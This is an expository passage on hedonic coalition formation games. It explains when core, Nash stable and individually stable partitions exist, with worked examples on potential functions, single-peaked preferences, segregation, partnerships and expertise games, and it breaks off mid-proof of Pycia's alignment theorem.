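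Every move in the table shows that the partition it starts from is neither in the core nor individually stable. When player 2 joins player 1, both strictly gain, so they form a blocking coalition. The move also violates individual stability, because only player 2 changes groups and player 1 does not object. A player who leaves a bad group to be alone is a blocking coalition of one, and no one else is in the new group to object.

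The moves can cycle forever. Starting from {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, player 2 leaves player 3 for player 1. Then 4 leaves 5 for 3, 1 leaves 2 for 5, 3 leaves 4 for 2, and 5 leaves 1 for 4, which restores the original partition. Each move changes three payoffs: the player who moves goes from 1 to 2, the player who was alone goes from 0 to 1, and the abandoned player drops from 2 to 0.

The exact values hardly matter. Sung and Dimitrov (2008), in *Computational complexity in additive hedonic games*, use the mirror image of this game with any two unequal positive values for the neighbours and a sufficiently large dislike of everyone else. In one version the values are 17 and 18, so even a slight preference for one neighbour can leave the game with no stable partition. If the two values were equal, player 2 would have no reason to leave player 3, and {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} would be in the core.

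The number of players matters much more. With four or six players round the table and the same values, everyone can pair off with a neighbour. In each pair, the player on the right is with their favourite neighbour. The player on the left would prefer their own left neighbour, but that neighbour is already with their favourite and would refuse. The cycles that prevent stability in these games all have an odd number of members, three or five, so pairing always leaves out somebody whom another player can join.

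Sung and Dimitrov also show that adding a sixth player can restore stability. In the version with values 1 and 2, players 1 and 6 value each other at 1, while player 6 and each of the others dislike one another. The partition {1,6}, {2,3}, {4,5} is then individually stable. Player 2 would still like to be with player 1, but player 1 already gets 1 from player 6 and would gain nothing from a swap. The players may not reach this partition, because if player 6 stays alone, the other five can go round the same loop as before.

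### How tidy can the preferences be?

Sung and Dimitrov trace the five-player game to an example with no individually stable partition in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's 2002 paper. Preferences in the round-table game are additively separable and mutual. Mutual means that if one player doesn't dislike another, the other doesn't dislike them either. So individual stability can fail even without a one-sided chase like Bob's pursuit of Alice.

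Suksompong reports that Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that individually stable partitions may not exist even when preferences are additively separable, mutual and "single-peaked on a tree". Roughly, the last condition means that the players can be placed on a branching network with no loops so that each player's liking for others only falls along any path leading away from a favourite. This is a natural condition to try if the round table seems to cause the instability, because a tree has no loops, but the players' moves can still form one.

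In an anonymous hedonic game, players care only about the size of their group, not who is in it. Bogomolnaia and Jackson constructed such a game with 63 players and no individually stable partition. Other researchers repeatedly asked for a smaller example, and *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022) gives one with 15 players, none of whom is ever indifferent between two sizes.

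Some conditions do remove the cycles, and symmetry is one of them. If any two players value each other equally, and preferences are additively separable, a Nash stable partition always exists. The round table isn't symmetric, because player 1 values player 2 at 1 and player 2 values player 1 at 2. But symmetry does not save the core. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, adapt a six-player example from Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez with these values:

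- 6 for the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6
- 5 for the pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1
- 4 for any two of players 1, 3 and 5
- −33 for every other pair

Two players who value each other at −33 can't be in the same group in a core partition, because either would rather be alone. The remaining groups include three trios, {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,1}, whose members get 10, 11 and 9 in the order listed. Any two of these trios share a player, so at most one can form. Player 3 prefers {3,4,5} to {1,2,3}, player 5 prefers {5,6,1} to {3,4,5}, and player 1 prefers {1,2,3} to {5,6,1}. Players 1, 3 and 5 therefore form the same cycle as in the three-player game.

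If {1,2,3} forms, player 4 can get at most 5 from the players who remain, and player 5 at most 6. The trio {3,4,5} then blocks the partition, since its members would get 10, 11 and 9, and player 3 gets only 9 in {1,2,3}. The same argument applies to the other two trios. If none of the three forms, nobody in a tolerable group gets more than 8, so all three trios block. The core is therefore empty.

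Yet {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4} is Nash stable. Player 3 would drop from 9 to 6 by joining player 4, and player 4 would lose heavily by joining either of the other groups. Upsetting this partition requires players 3, 4 and 5 to leave three different groups at the same time. In the round table game, a single player's move was always enough to upset a partition, so there was no such gap between the core and individual stability.

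### Why contractual individual stability never fails

Every game above has a contractually individually stable partition, as Ballester's theorem guarantees. Bullinger and Kraiczy explain that in additively separable games, every permitted move raises the players' total utility, so the moves can't form a loop.

The loops in the other games depend on moves that hurt a player who can't veto them. At the round table, each time someone moves, that player and the player who was alone each gain 1 and the abandoned player loses 2, so the total stays at 6. If Alice values Bob's company at −1 and Bob values hers at 1, he gains 1 and she loses 1 when he joins her, and she gains 1 and he loses 1 when she leaves. Requiring everyone's consent rules out all of these moves.

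What the guarantee delivers can be poor. Aziz and colleagues give an algorithm that always finds a contractually individually stable partition when preferences are additively separable. It picks a player as leader and gives the leader everyone still available whom the leader likes. It then adds any available player whom some member likes and no member dislikes, and starts again with a new leader from those who remain. (A remaining player can also join an earlier group whose members are all indifferent to them, if that is better for the player than starting a new group.)

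At the round table, if player 1 leads first, player 1 takes both neighbours, players 5 and 2. Nobody else is acceptable to all three, so players 3 and 4 form the other group. Player 1 gets 3, the best possible outcome. Players 2 and 5 aren't neighbours and dislike each other, so player 2 gets −2 and player 5 gets −3. Both would rather be alone, but player 1 would veto either departure. The partition {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} is also contractually individually stable, and nobody in it is worse off than alone.

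The guarantee also depends on which group sizes the rules allow. In *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025) distinguish rules that require the group a player leaves to still have a permitted size from rules that don't. This difference can determine whether a stable partition exists. Suppose four players must form groups of two or three, so they have to split into two pairs. Player 1 values each of the others at 1, and the others are indifferent to everyone. In any pairing, joining the other pair would raise player 1's utility from 1 to 2 and hurt nobody. If player 1 may leave a partner alone, no permitted partition is contractually individually stable. Otherwise, player 1 has to stay, and all three pairings are stable.

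## Two conditions under which individually stable partitions exist

Some games have no individually stable partition, but Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that either of two conditions guarantees one. The first is that any two players value each other equally and a player's payoff is the sum of the values they place on the other members of their group. The second is that groups can be ordered by some characteristic, such as size, and each player has a favourite point on that scale and likes groups less the further they are from it.

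### When any two players value each other equally

Let vᵢⱼ be the value that player i gives player j in an additively separable game. The game is symmetric if vᵢⱼ = vⱼᵢ for every pair, so that each pair has a single value. For any partition π, add up the values of all pairs who share a group:

Φ(π) = the sum of vᵢⱼ over all pairs {i, j} in the same group of π.

Suppose player i moves from one group to another. Pairs that don't include i are unaffected. Φ loses the values of i's pairs with the old teammates, which add up to i's old payoff, and gains the values of i's pairs with the new ones, which add up to i's new payoff. The change in Φ therefore equals i's gain.

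So Φ rises whenever one player makes a move that benefits them. Such a function is called a potential function. There are finitely many partitions, so one of them has the highest Φ, and no player can gain by moving from it. That partition is Nash stable, and therefore individually stable. Players who move one at a time, each for their own benefit, also never return to an earlier partition, so they must eventually stop at a stable one, wherever they start.

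For example, let players 1 and 2 value each other at 3, players 1 and 3 at 1, and players 2 and 3 at −2.

| Partition | Φ | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | A move that benefits the mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Player 2 joins player 1 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 | 3, 3, 0 | None |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | Player 1 joins player 2 |
| {2,3}, {1} | −2 | 0, −2, −2 | Player 2 leaves to be alone |
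| {1,2,3} | 2 | 4, 1, −1 | Player 3 leaves to be alone |

The partition {1,2}, {3} has the highest total and is the only Nash stable one. Player 1 would like player 3 to join, but joining would take player 3 from 0 to −1.

The players can reach this partition by an indirect route. If everyone starts alone, player 3 might join player 1, which raises Φ from 0 to 1. Player 2 then joins them, raising Φ to 2. Player 3 is now worse off than alone and leaves, raising Φ to 3. Each mover gains 1. When player 2 joins, player 1 gains 3 and player 3 loses 2, so together they also gain 1. In a symmetric game, the other players' combined gain always equals the mover's, because each pair's value counts once for each partner. The sum of all payoffs is therefore 2Φ, and it rises by twice the mover's gain.

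Symmetry is a demanding condition because it rules out one-sided chases like Bob's pursuit of Alice. Bullinger notes in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that such chases occur in most classes of hedonic games, with symmetric additively separable games among the exceptions. Values are more likely to be symmetric when they come from something the two players share, such as how far apart they live, than from personal liking.

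### Why the argument does not extend to groups of movers

The six-player game with an empty core, which goes back to Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, is symmetric, yet moves by groups of three can form a cycle. Starting from {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4}, players 3, 4 and 5 form a trio, giving {3,4,5}, {1,2}, {6}. Players 5, 6 and 1 then form a trio, giving {5,6,1}, {3,4}, {2}. Finally, players 1, 2 and 3 form a trio, which restores the original partition.

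All three partitions have Φ = 21, the highest value in this game, so they are Nash stable. When players 3, 4 and 5 form their trio, they gain 1, 11 and 3, a total of 15. The players they leave behind, 1, 2 and 6, lose 4, 5 and 6, which is also 15.

The three movers come from different groups, so they create three new pairs, worth 6, 5 and 4. Each new pair adds to the payoffs of two movers but adds to Φ only once. In general, when several players form a new coalition, Φ changes by the sum of their gains minus the values of the new pairs among them. When a single player joins a group that stays put, there are no such pairs, so Φ changes by exactly that player's gain. Some symmetric games do have core partitions. *Coalition formation games with separable preferences* (Burani and Zwicker, 2003) gives sufficient conditions for this, based on how the utility functions can be decomposed into vectors.

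Replacement also involves more than one player, so the partition with the highest Φ need not be group stable. Suppose four players have these pair values:

- 5 for players 1 and 2, and for players 3 and 4
- 6 for players 2 and 3
- 0 for players 1 and 4
- −10 for players 1 and 3, and for players 2 and 4

The partition {1,2}, {3,4} has the highest total, 10, and is Nash stable. But player 3 can take player 1's place beside player 2, and players 2 and 3 then each go from 5 to 6. The new partition, {2,3}, {1,4}, is group stable even though its total is only 6, because players 2 and 3 now have their favourite partners.

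### Values for whole sub-teams

Suksompong extends the potential argument from pairs to sub-teams of any size. We can write any player's utility as a sum over sub-teams, and the argument works for games in which each sub-team C has the same value w(C) for all its members. He calls these games subset-neutral. In his illustration, a police chief assigns teams of officers from the same subdivision to cases, and an officer's payoff from being in a subdivision is the sum of the values of the teams the officer will work in.

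The potential function is now the sum of w over every sub-team inside every group. When a player moves, only the sub-teams that include that player change, so the potential again rises by exactly the mover's gain. A Nash stable partition therefore exists.

Players can still disagree about which coalition is better. Suppose the pairs {1,3} and {2,4} are each worth 1, and all other sub-teams of up to three players are worth 0. Player 1 gets 1 from {1,2,3} and 0 from {1,2,4}, while player 2 gets 0 from {1,2,3} and 1 from {1,2,4}. But the cycle of favourite partners from the three-player game, in which player 1 prefers player 2 to player 3, player 2 prefers player 3 to player 1, and player 3 prefers player 1 to player 2, is impossible because it would require w({1,2}) > w({1,3}) > w({2,3}) > w({1,2}).

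Suksompong also shows that the result covers every game in which all players have the same payoffs and care only about group size. For example, a teacher may assign different amounts of work to groups of different sizes, so that each of three students gets a payoff of 50 alone, 70 in a pair and 60 in a trio. Each student then contributes 50 to their own payoff, and each pair adds 20 to the payoff of each member. A student in the trio belongs to two pairs, so the trio itself adds −30, since 50 + 20 + 20 − 30 = 60.

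| Partition | Potential | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 150 | 150 |
| A pair and one student alone | 170 | 190 |
| Everyone together | 180 | 180 |

The student who is alone gains 10 by joining the pair, and the potential rises by 10. Each member of the pair loses 10, so the sum of payoffs falls. Selfish moves always raise this sum when only pairs have value, but they can lower it when larger sub-teams matter. The trio is the only Nash stable partition here. If the pair may refuse the third student, the partition into a pair and a single student is also individually stable.

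### Groups ordered by size

Bogomolnaia and Jackson's other condition concerns a characteristic by which all groups can be ordered. The simplest is the number of members. A player's preferences over sizes are single-peaked if the player has a favourite size, the peak, and never prefers a size to one that lies between it and the peak. Someone whose peak is three may prefer two to four or four to two, but can't prefer five to four.

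Five students have these single-peaked preferences over the size of their study group:

- Ana: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 5
- Ben: 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 5
- Chloe: 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 5
- Dev: 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 5 ≻ 1
- Eli: 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1

Everyone starts alone, and students can join any group whose members don't object. Eli joins Dev, and Ben joins Chloe. Chloe would prefer a group of three, so she leaves Ben and joins Dev and Eli, who both welcome her. The partition is now {Ana}, {Ben}, {Chloe, Dev, Eli}. Ana, Chloe and Dev are in groups of their favourite size. Eli would like a bigger group, but there isn't one to join. Ben would like to join Ana, but she would object, so the partition is individually stable.

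It is not Nash stable, because Ben would join Ana if he didn't need her consent. In fact, this game has no Nash stable partition:

1. Ana must be alone, since she would leave any group.
2. Ben must then be in a pair with Chloe, Dev or Eli, since otherwise he would join Ana.
3. If the other two of Chloe, Dev and Eli are together, Ben's partner leaves him and joins them, because all three prefer a group of three to a pair.
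4. If those two are apart, either of them gains by joining the other.

Single-peakedness restricts how a player's liking for a group changes as the group grows or shrinks. A player who likes company can still pursue one who likes to be alone. Alice and Bob are again the simplest case, with Alice's peak at a group of one and Bob's at a group of two.

### Why single-peaked preferences prevent loops

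Bogomolnaia and Jackson construct an individually stable partition by starting with everyone alone and making a specific sequence of moves. *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* gives the stronger result that, from any starting partition, every sequence of moves that benefit the mover and hurt nobody in the new group eventually stops.

To see why, suppose that a sequence of such moves could return to the starting partition. Let m be the size of the smallest group that anyone leaves during this cycle. When someone leaves a group of this size, m − 1 players remain. Their group must change again for the original group to re-form. By the choice of m, nobody leaves a group that small, so some player x must join it.

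Player x must come from a group of size M > m, because groups smaller than m lose nobody and moving from one group of size m to another would not be a gain. Since x preferred m to M, x's peak is below M.

Since the moves form a loop, x must at some point be in a group of size M again. But x never gets back there, as the ways in which x's group can change show:

- If x moves, x gains.
- If somebody joins x's group, x must have consented, so x is no worse off.
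- If somebody leaves, the group shrinks by one. As long as it has at least m members, its new size lies between two sizes that x prefers to M, or equals m, so x prefers it to M too.
- If the group falls below m members, nobody leaves it, and it can only grow back through size m, which x prefers to M.

So x is always either in a group smaller than m or in one whose size x strictly prefers to M. The moves therefore can't form a cycle, so they must stop. If players are never indifferent between two sizes, the number of moves grows at most in proportion to n³, where n is the number of players.

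The proof requires the sizes to be in their natural order, because a group that loses a member then moves one place down the order. In the 15-player game with no individually stable partition, every player's preferences are single-peaked if the sizes are arranged as 1, 2, 3, 13, 12, 15, 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 4. The argument fails there because a group of 13 that loses a member becomes a group of 12, which is further from size 3 in that arrangement.

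The resulting partition depends on the order in which players move. The partition that Bogomolnaia and Jackson construct has the further property that no other partition would make everyone strictly better off. If players move in an arbitrary order, they may reach a partition without this property.

### Groups ordered by their mix of members

Players may also care about characteristics of a group other than its size. In *Hedonic Diversity Games*, Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi (2019) study players of two types who care about the share of each type in their group. At a conference dinner, for instance, some junior researchers may want to sit with one another, while others would rather meet senior ones. Bredereck and colleagues adapt Bogomolnaia and Jackson's procedure to prove that an individually stable partition exists if preferences over this share are single-peaked.

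The core can still be empty. In their example there are seven senior and two junior researchers. Four of the seniors and one junior, whom we can call the regulars, most like a table that is 6/7 senior. A fifth senior's favourite share is 5/6, and the two remaining seniors and the other junior prefer 3/4. The tables can then change as follows:

1. The regulars sit with the fifth senior, which makes the table 5/6 senior.
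2. The regulars leave the fifth senior and form a table with the last two seniors, which is 6/7 senior.
3. Those two seniors leave to sit with the fifth senior and the other junior, at a table that is 3/4 senior.
4. The fifth senior goes back to the regulars, which restores the 5/6 table.

Everyone at each new table prefers it to the one they left. This is another cycle of three, even though each person's preferences are single-peaked.

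Boehmer and Elkind (2019), in *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games*, later proved that individually stable partitions exist in these games whatever the players' preferences over the share. Single-peakedness is therefore sufficient but not necessary when there are two types. Boehmer and Elkind also found a game with three types that has no individually stable partition.

### People who prefer others like themselves

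In *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation* (Milchtaich and Winter, 2001), people have a characteristic, such as age or income, and want to be with others who are similar. The distance between two people measures how different they are, and each person wants the smallest possible average distance to the other members of their group. Someone alone has an average distance of 0, the best possible, so if people could start new groups, they would always split up until nobody shared a group with anyone different. Milchtaich and Winter therefore fix the number of groups, as when there are only so many neighbourhoods to live in. People can move freely between the existing groups but can't start new ones.

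Their notion of stability is close to Nash stability but leaves out the option of going off alone, so they can't directly apply Bogomolnaia and Jackson's results, in which players always have that option.

With a fixed number of groups, a stable partition may not exist. Milchtaich and Winter's example has five people at the points (0, 0), (0, 47), (55, 62), (101, 55) and (74, −34) in the plane, and two groups. If we number the people in that order, five of the fifteen possible partitions form a loop:

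| Groups | Who moves | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4,5} | Person 3 | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| {1,2,3}, {4,5} | Person 4 | 93.0 | 87.6 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {5} | Person 1 | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| {1,5}, {2,3,4} | Person 2 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| {1,2,5}, {3,4} | Person 5 | 95.6 | 95.4 |

Person 5's move restores the partition in the top row. In each of the other ten partitions, somebody also wants to move.

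The potential argument doesn't apply here, even though distances are symmetric, because people care about the average distance rather than the sum. If they cared about the sum, this would be a symmetric additively separable game in which each pair's value is minus its distance, and the partition with the smallest total distance inside groups would be stable. The loop would stop at {1,2,3}, {4,5}, because person 4's distance to person 5 is 93, while the distances to the other three add up to 263. With averages, person 4 is better off joining the other three, even though most of them are far away, because person 3 is close.

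Milchtaich and Winter prove that a stable partition exists for any number of groups when the characteristic is one-dimensional, meaning that everyone can be placed on a line. For two groups, they credit the argument to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied segregation. The argument considers only partitions in which everyone to the left of some point is in one group and everyone to the right is in the other. If the person in a group who is nearest the boundary doesn't want to cross it, nobody else in that group does either, because they are further from the other group.

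Suppose five people aged 20, 24, 26, 27 and 40 join two clubs, and the 20-year-old starts in one club with everyone else in the other. The 24-year-old moves because their average distance from the others in their club is 7 years, and they would be only 4 years from the 20-year-old. The 26-year-old moves next, reducing their average distance from 7.5 to 4, and the 27-year-old follows, going from 13 to about 3.7. The 40-year-old, now alone, has no reason to move, and none of the others wants to join them. The boundary between the clubs always moves in the same direction because anyone who has just crossed it is content to stay, so the process has to end.

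Stable partitions on a line don't always separate people in this way. Milchtaich and Winter give an example of eight people, with characteristics 0, 5, 5 and 5 in one group and 4, 4, 4 and 9 in the other. The person at 0 has an average distance of 5 from the rest of the group and would have 5.25 in the other group. Those at 5 have about 1.67 and would have 1.75. The same numbers apply to the other group, so nobody wants to move. But everyone's average distance would be smaller if the groups were 0, 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 5, 9.

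This partition is stable against every move by a single person, but it is not group stable. If someone at 4 replaces the person at 0, the newcomer's average distance falls from about 1.67 to 1, and the average distance for each of the three people at 5 falls from about 1.67 to 0.33.

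## Teams that all members rank alike

If law firms divide their profits equally among their partners, any two lawyers who could both join either of two firms will agree on which is better, because each firm would pay them both the same. In *Partnerships*, Farrell and Scotchmer (1988) define a partnership as a coalition that divides its output equally, and prove that a core partition always exists if people can form partnerships freely.

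Suppose three lawyers would earn 10, 6 and 2 on their own. Any two who work together earn 1.6 times the sum of their solo earnings, because they share an office and cover for each other. All three together earn twice the sum of their solo earnings.

| Firm | Total earnings | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 alone | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer 2 alone | 6 | 6 |
| Lawyer 3 alone | 2 | 2 |
| Lawyers 1 and 2 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
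| Lawyers 1 and 3 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Lawyers 2 and 3 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| All three | 36 | 12 |

Lawyers 1 and 2 each get 12.8 as a pair, more than in any other firm, so they form a firm together and lawyer 3 works alone. No coalition blocks this partition, even though the lawyers earn 27.6 in total and could earn 36 as one firm. Splitting the 36 into 15, 14 and 7 would make all three better off. But an equal split gives each 12, so lawyers 1 and 2 would each lose 0.8 by taking on lawyer 3. Farrell and Scotchmer show more generally that equal sharing keeps partnerships inefficiently small when people differ in ability.

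### Form the best team, then repeat

A game has a common ranking if a single function w gives every coalition a number and all players prefer coalitions with higher numbers:

C ≿ᵢ D exactly when w(C) ≥ w(D), for every player i and all coalitions C and D that contain i.

In a partnership, w is output per head, and for students who share a mark, it is the mark. The students may value a given mark differently, as long as they all prefer higher marks.

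A simple procedure then finds a core partition:

1. Among all coalitions that the remaining players could form, find the one with the highest w.
2. Form it and remove its members.
3. Repeat until no players remain.

To see why it works, call the coalitions S₁, S₂ and so on, in the order they form. The members of S₁ are in their best possible coalition, so they can't strictly gain, and no blocking coalition includes any of them. Any blocking coalition would therefore consist of players who remained when S₂ formed. No coalition of those players ranks above S₂, so the members of S₂ can't strictly gain either. The same argument applies to each later coalition in turn, so no blocking coalition exists.

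The procedure also works if only teams of one size a can form. It then produces a partition that no other team of size a blocks, so the partition is group stable. A group stable partition therefore always exists for students who share a mark and must work in teams of three, and for teams whose members all rank them by expected ability.

If no two coalitions tie, the core partition is unique. S₁ blocks any partition that does not include it, so every core partition must include S₁. It must then include S₂, and so on. Farrell and Scotchmer call the core partition "generically unique", meaning that there can be more than one only if coalitions happen to tie. There can be more group stable partitions than core partitions. The nine-player game with the valuable trio {1,4,7} has a common ranking, and its partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} is group stable but not in the core.

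### Moves that cannot form a loop

Players who start from some other partition can also reach the core by themselves. *Hedonic Expertise Games* (Caskurlu, Kizilkaya and Ozen, 2020) describes an argument for the case in which every member of C receives the payoff w(C). The argument uses lists of everyone's payoffs, ordered from highest to lowest. Two lists are compared by the first place where they differ, like words in a dictionary.

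Suppose a coalition T blocks the current partition and its members leave to form it. Each of them now gets w(T), which is more than before. Anyone who was already getting w(T) or more had no teammate in T, because teammates get the same payoff, so their payoffs don't change. The new list therefore has at least one more entry of w(T) or higher, and it comes later in the dictionary order. This happens every time a coalition blocks, so the players can never return to an earlier partition and must eventually stop at one that no coalition blocks.

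The argument also covers replacements in which the displaced member takes the newcomer's old place. When Dev replaced Chloe in the class project, the marks went from 65, 65, 65, 60, 60, 60 to 75, 75, 75, 45, 45, 45. The total fell from 375 to 360, but the new list ranks higher because its top entry rose. A series of replacements therefore has to end in a group stable partition, even if each one lowers the marks of the students left behind.

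### Less agreement, and ties

At each step, the procedure needs only one top coalition among the remaining players, who can disagree about other coalitions. A coalition S is a top coalition of a set of players V if every member of S finds S at least as good as any other coalition they could form within V. A game has the top-coalition property if every non-empty set of players has a top coalition. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez used this property in their 2001 paper, and the proof that the outcome is in the core is the same as before. The three-player game with a cycle of favourite partners lacks the property, because in each pair one player would rather be with the third.

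Ties make individual stability harder to guarantee. Suksompong gives this common ranking of three players' coalitions:

{1,2} ∼ {1,2,3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1} ≻ {1,3} ≻ {2,3} ≻ {3}

If the procedure picks {1,2} first, player 3 ends up alone and would gain by joining the other two, who wouldn't mind. So the partition, though in the core, is not individually stable. Picking {1,2,3} avoids the problem. Suksompong proves that if the procedure always picks the largest of the tied coalitions, its outcome is both in the core and individually stable.

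The proof shows that a player i can't gain by going alone or by joining a coalition that formed after i's own, because both options were available when i's coalition formed. If i wants to join a coalition T that formed earlier, the members of T would object. Player i was still available when T formed, so the procedure could have picked T ∪ {i}. It picked the smaller T, so T ∪ {i} must rank strictly lower.

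This refinement relies on a full common ranking. In another of Suksompong's games, which has only the top-coalition property, players 1 and 2 have two equal favourites, {1,2} and {1,2,3}, while player 3 would rather be with just one of them than with both. Player 3's preference prevents {1,2,3} from being a top coalition, so the procedure must pick {1,2}. This leaves player 3 alone, who would gain by joining players 1 and 2 and leave them no worse off. Putting all three together is both individually stable and in the core, but the procedure can't produce that partition.

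### What a common ranking leaves open

Nash stability can still fail, as it does in Suksompong's ranking of seven coalitions. The procedure forms {1,2} there, and player 3 then wants to join, but players 1 and 2 don't want a third member. Caskurlu and colleagues give a two-player version of Bob's pursuit of Alice, in which player 1 gets 1 alone, player 2 gets 3 alone, and each gets 2 if they are together. Both players value the pair equally, but player 1 cannot get the payoff that player 2 gets alone.

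The strict core can also be empty. In Suksompong's example, each of three players gets 1 in a pair and 0 alone or in a group of three. If players 1 and 2 are a pair, player 2 could switch to player 3 without losing anything, and player 3 would gain. That is enough to block the partition, because the strict core lets a group deviate when at least one member gains and none loses. The other two pairs are blocked in the same way, and if nobody is in a pair, any two players gain by forming one.

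Even when a game has both Nash stable partitions and core partitions, no partition may be both. In another of Suksompong's games, five players each get 0 alone, 2 in a pair, 1 in a trio and 0 in anything larger. The partition {1,2}, {3,4,5} is Nash stable, because a member of the trio who joined the pair would still get 1. But it is not in the core, because players 3 and 4 would both gain by leaving as a pair. A core partition can't include a group of three or more, since any two of its members would gain by leaving together. At least one of the five players must therefore be alone, and that player would gain by joining a pair, so the partition is not Nash stable.

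### Teams whose members complement each other

Caskurlu and colleagues study a common ranking based on the whole mix of skills in a team. In a hedonic expertise game, each person has a level in each of several skills. A team's level in a skill is that of its best member, and its score is the sum of these levels. Each member's payoff is the team's score. Teams have a maximum size, because otherwise everybody would be best off in one big team.

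In their example, a class project requires Python, Java and SQL. Alice's levels are 1, 3 and 3, and Bob's are 3, 3 and 1. The better of the two has level 3 in each language, so together they score 9. We can add Carol, with 1, 3 and 2, and Dan, with 3, 0 and 0, and limit teams to two people.

| Team | Python | Java | SQL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Alice and Dan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
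| Bob and Carol | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Carol and Dan | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Alice and Carol | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Bob and Dan | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Dan knows only Python but is as useful to Alice as Bob is, because Python is her only weakness. But Dan adds nothing for Bob, who would score 7 alone. So no single ranking of teammates holds for everyone.

If Alice works with Bob, and Carol with Dan, the partition is in the core. Dan would rather be with Alice, but she would not gain from the change. The partition of Alice with Dan and Bob with Carol is in the core for the same reason. Neither is in the strict core, because in each Alice is indifferent between her partner and someone who would gain by replacing that partner. The third partition, Alice with Carol and Bob with Dan, gives everyone 7. It is not in the core, because Alice and Bob would both rather work together.

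All three pairings are Nash stable, since every team is full and nobody gains by working alone. Caskurlu and colleagues prove that there is always a partition that is Nash stable, in the core and Pareto optimal. Pareto optimal means that no other partition would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. The pairing in which everyone gets 7 is not Pareto optimal, because both of the others are better for all four people.

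The proof uses the ordered list of payoffs again. When a player gains by joining a team that has room, the team's existing members don't lose, because an extra member never lowers a team's score. The only people who can lose are the mover's old teammates, and they were getting less than the mover gets now. So the list moves up, as it does when a coalition blocks or when a change benefits someone and hurts nobody. The partition with the highest list therefore passes all three tests. The proof fails without the assumption that an extra member never lowers the score, as in the two-player game where player 2 is better off alone.

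Players can find a Nash stable partition fairly quickly if skill levels are whole numbers up to some fixed maximum. Caskurlu and colleagues start with as many full teams as possible and put any leftover people in one smaller team. When someone on a full team gains by joining the smaller one, enough of their old teammates follow to fill it, and the rest become the new leftovers. Each round raises the score of a full team by at least 1. With 32 students, teams of up to five, and three skills with levels from 0 to 3, there are six full teams with scores of at most 9, so the process ends after at most 54 rounds of three moves each, or 162 moves.

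Core partitions are harder to find, because the procedure has to identify the best team at every step, and a hundred people can form about 17 trillion teams of ten. Caskurlu and colleagues instead build each team one person at a time, always adding whoever raises the score most. If returns diminish, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to a small team as to a larger team that includes everyone on the small team, each team built this way has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

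For example, suppose six skills matter and teams have at most two members. Eve has skills 1 to 3, Frank has 4 to 6, and Grace has 2 to 5. The shortcut starts with Grace, who has the most skills, and adds Eve, for a score of 5. This leaves Frank alone with a score of 3. Eve and Frank would score 6 together, so they block the partition, but Eve would gain only 20%.

Repeating the shortcut gives a partition in which, for every team that could form, at least one member already gets 63% or more of what that team would score. Caskurlu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt this. A partition with this guarantee may not last if people would switch teams for a 10% gain.

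### When members get unequal shares

The three lawyers could do better together by dividing profits in the ratio 5:3:1, in proportion to their solo earnings. Each lawyer's share is then their weight in this ratio times the firm's earnings per unit of weight, so they all rank firms by earnings per unit of weight. This is 2 for a lawyer working alone, 3.2 for any pair and 4 for all three, so the firm of three forms and pays them 20, 12 and 4. Lawyer 2 gets slightly less than the 12.8 that equal sharing would give, but with these weights would get only 9.6 in a firm with lawyer 1 alone.

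Some rules for dividing profits do not give a stable result. Suppose there are four consultants, A, B, C and D, listed in order of seniority, and the most senior member of any firm takes half of the profit while the others split the rest equally. Only three firms would make a profit, and any two of them share a member, so only one can form.

| Firm | Profit | Shares | Firm that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
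| {A,C,D} | 12 | A 6, C 3, D 3 | {B,C}, where both get 4 |
| {B,C} | 8 | B 4, C 4 | {A,B}, where both get 5 |
| {A,B} | 10 | A 5, B 5 | {A,C,D}, where A gets 6 and C and D get 3 |

Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, identifies the property that such rules lack. Preferences are pairwise aligned if, for any two coalitions that each leave someone out, the players who belong to both agree on which is better. The seniority rule violates this. If {A,C} made a profit of 8 and {A,C,D} made 12, A would prefer the trio, where A gets 6 instead of 4, and C would prefer the pair, where C gets 4 instead of 3.

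Pycia proves that a sharing rule leads to a core partition for every possible set of outputs if and only if it always produces pairwise aligned preferences. The theorem assumes that each person's share rises continuously and without limit as output rises, and that a wide enough range of coalitions can form, such as when four or more players can form any coalition.

The proof that alignment is enough starts by ruling out cycles of three. Suppose player a prefers coalition Y to X, player b prefers Z to Y, and player c prefers X to Z. Take a coalition D that contains all three players, and set its output so that a ranks it between X and Y.

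1. Players a and b are both in D and Y, so b also prefers Y to D, and therefore prefers Z to D.
2. Players b and c are both in D and Z, so c also prefers Z to D, and therefore prefers X to D.
3. Players c and a are both in D and X, so a must prefer X to D as well.

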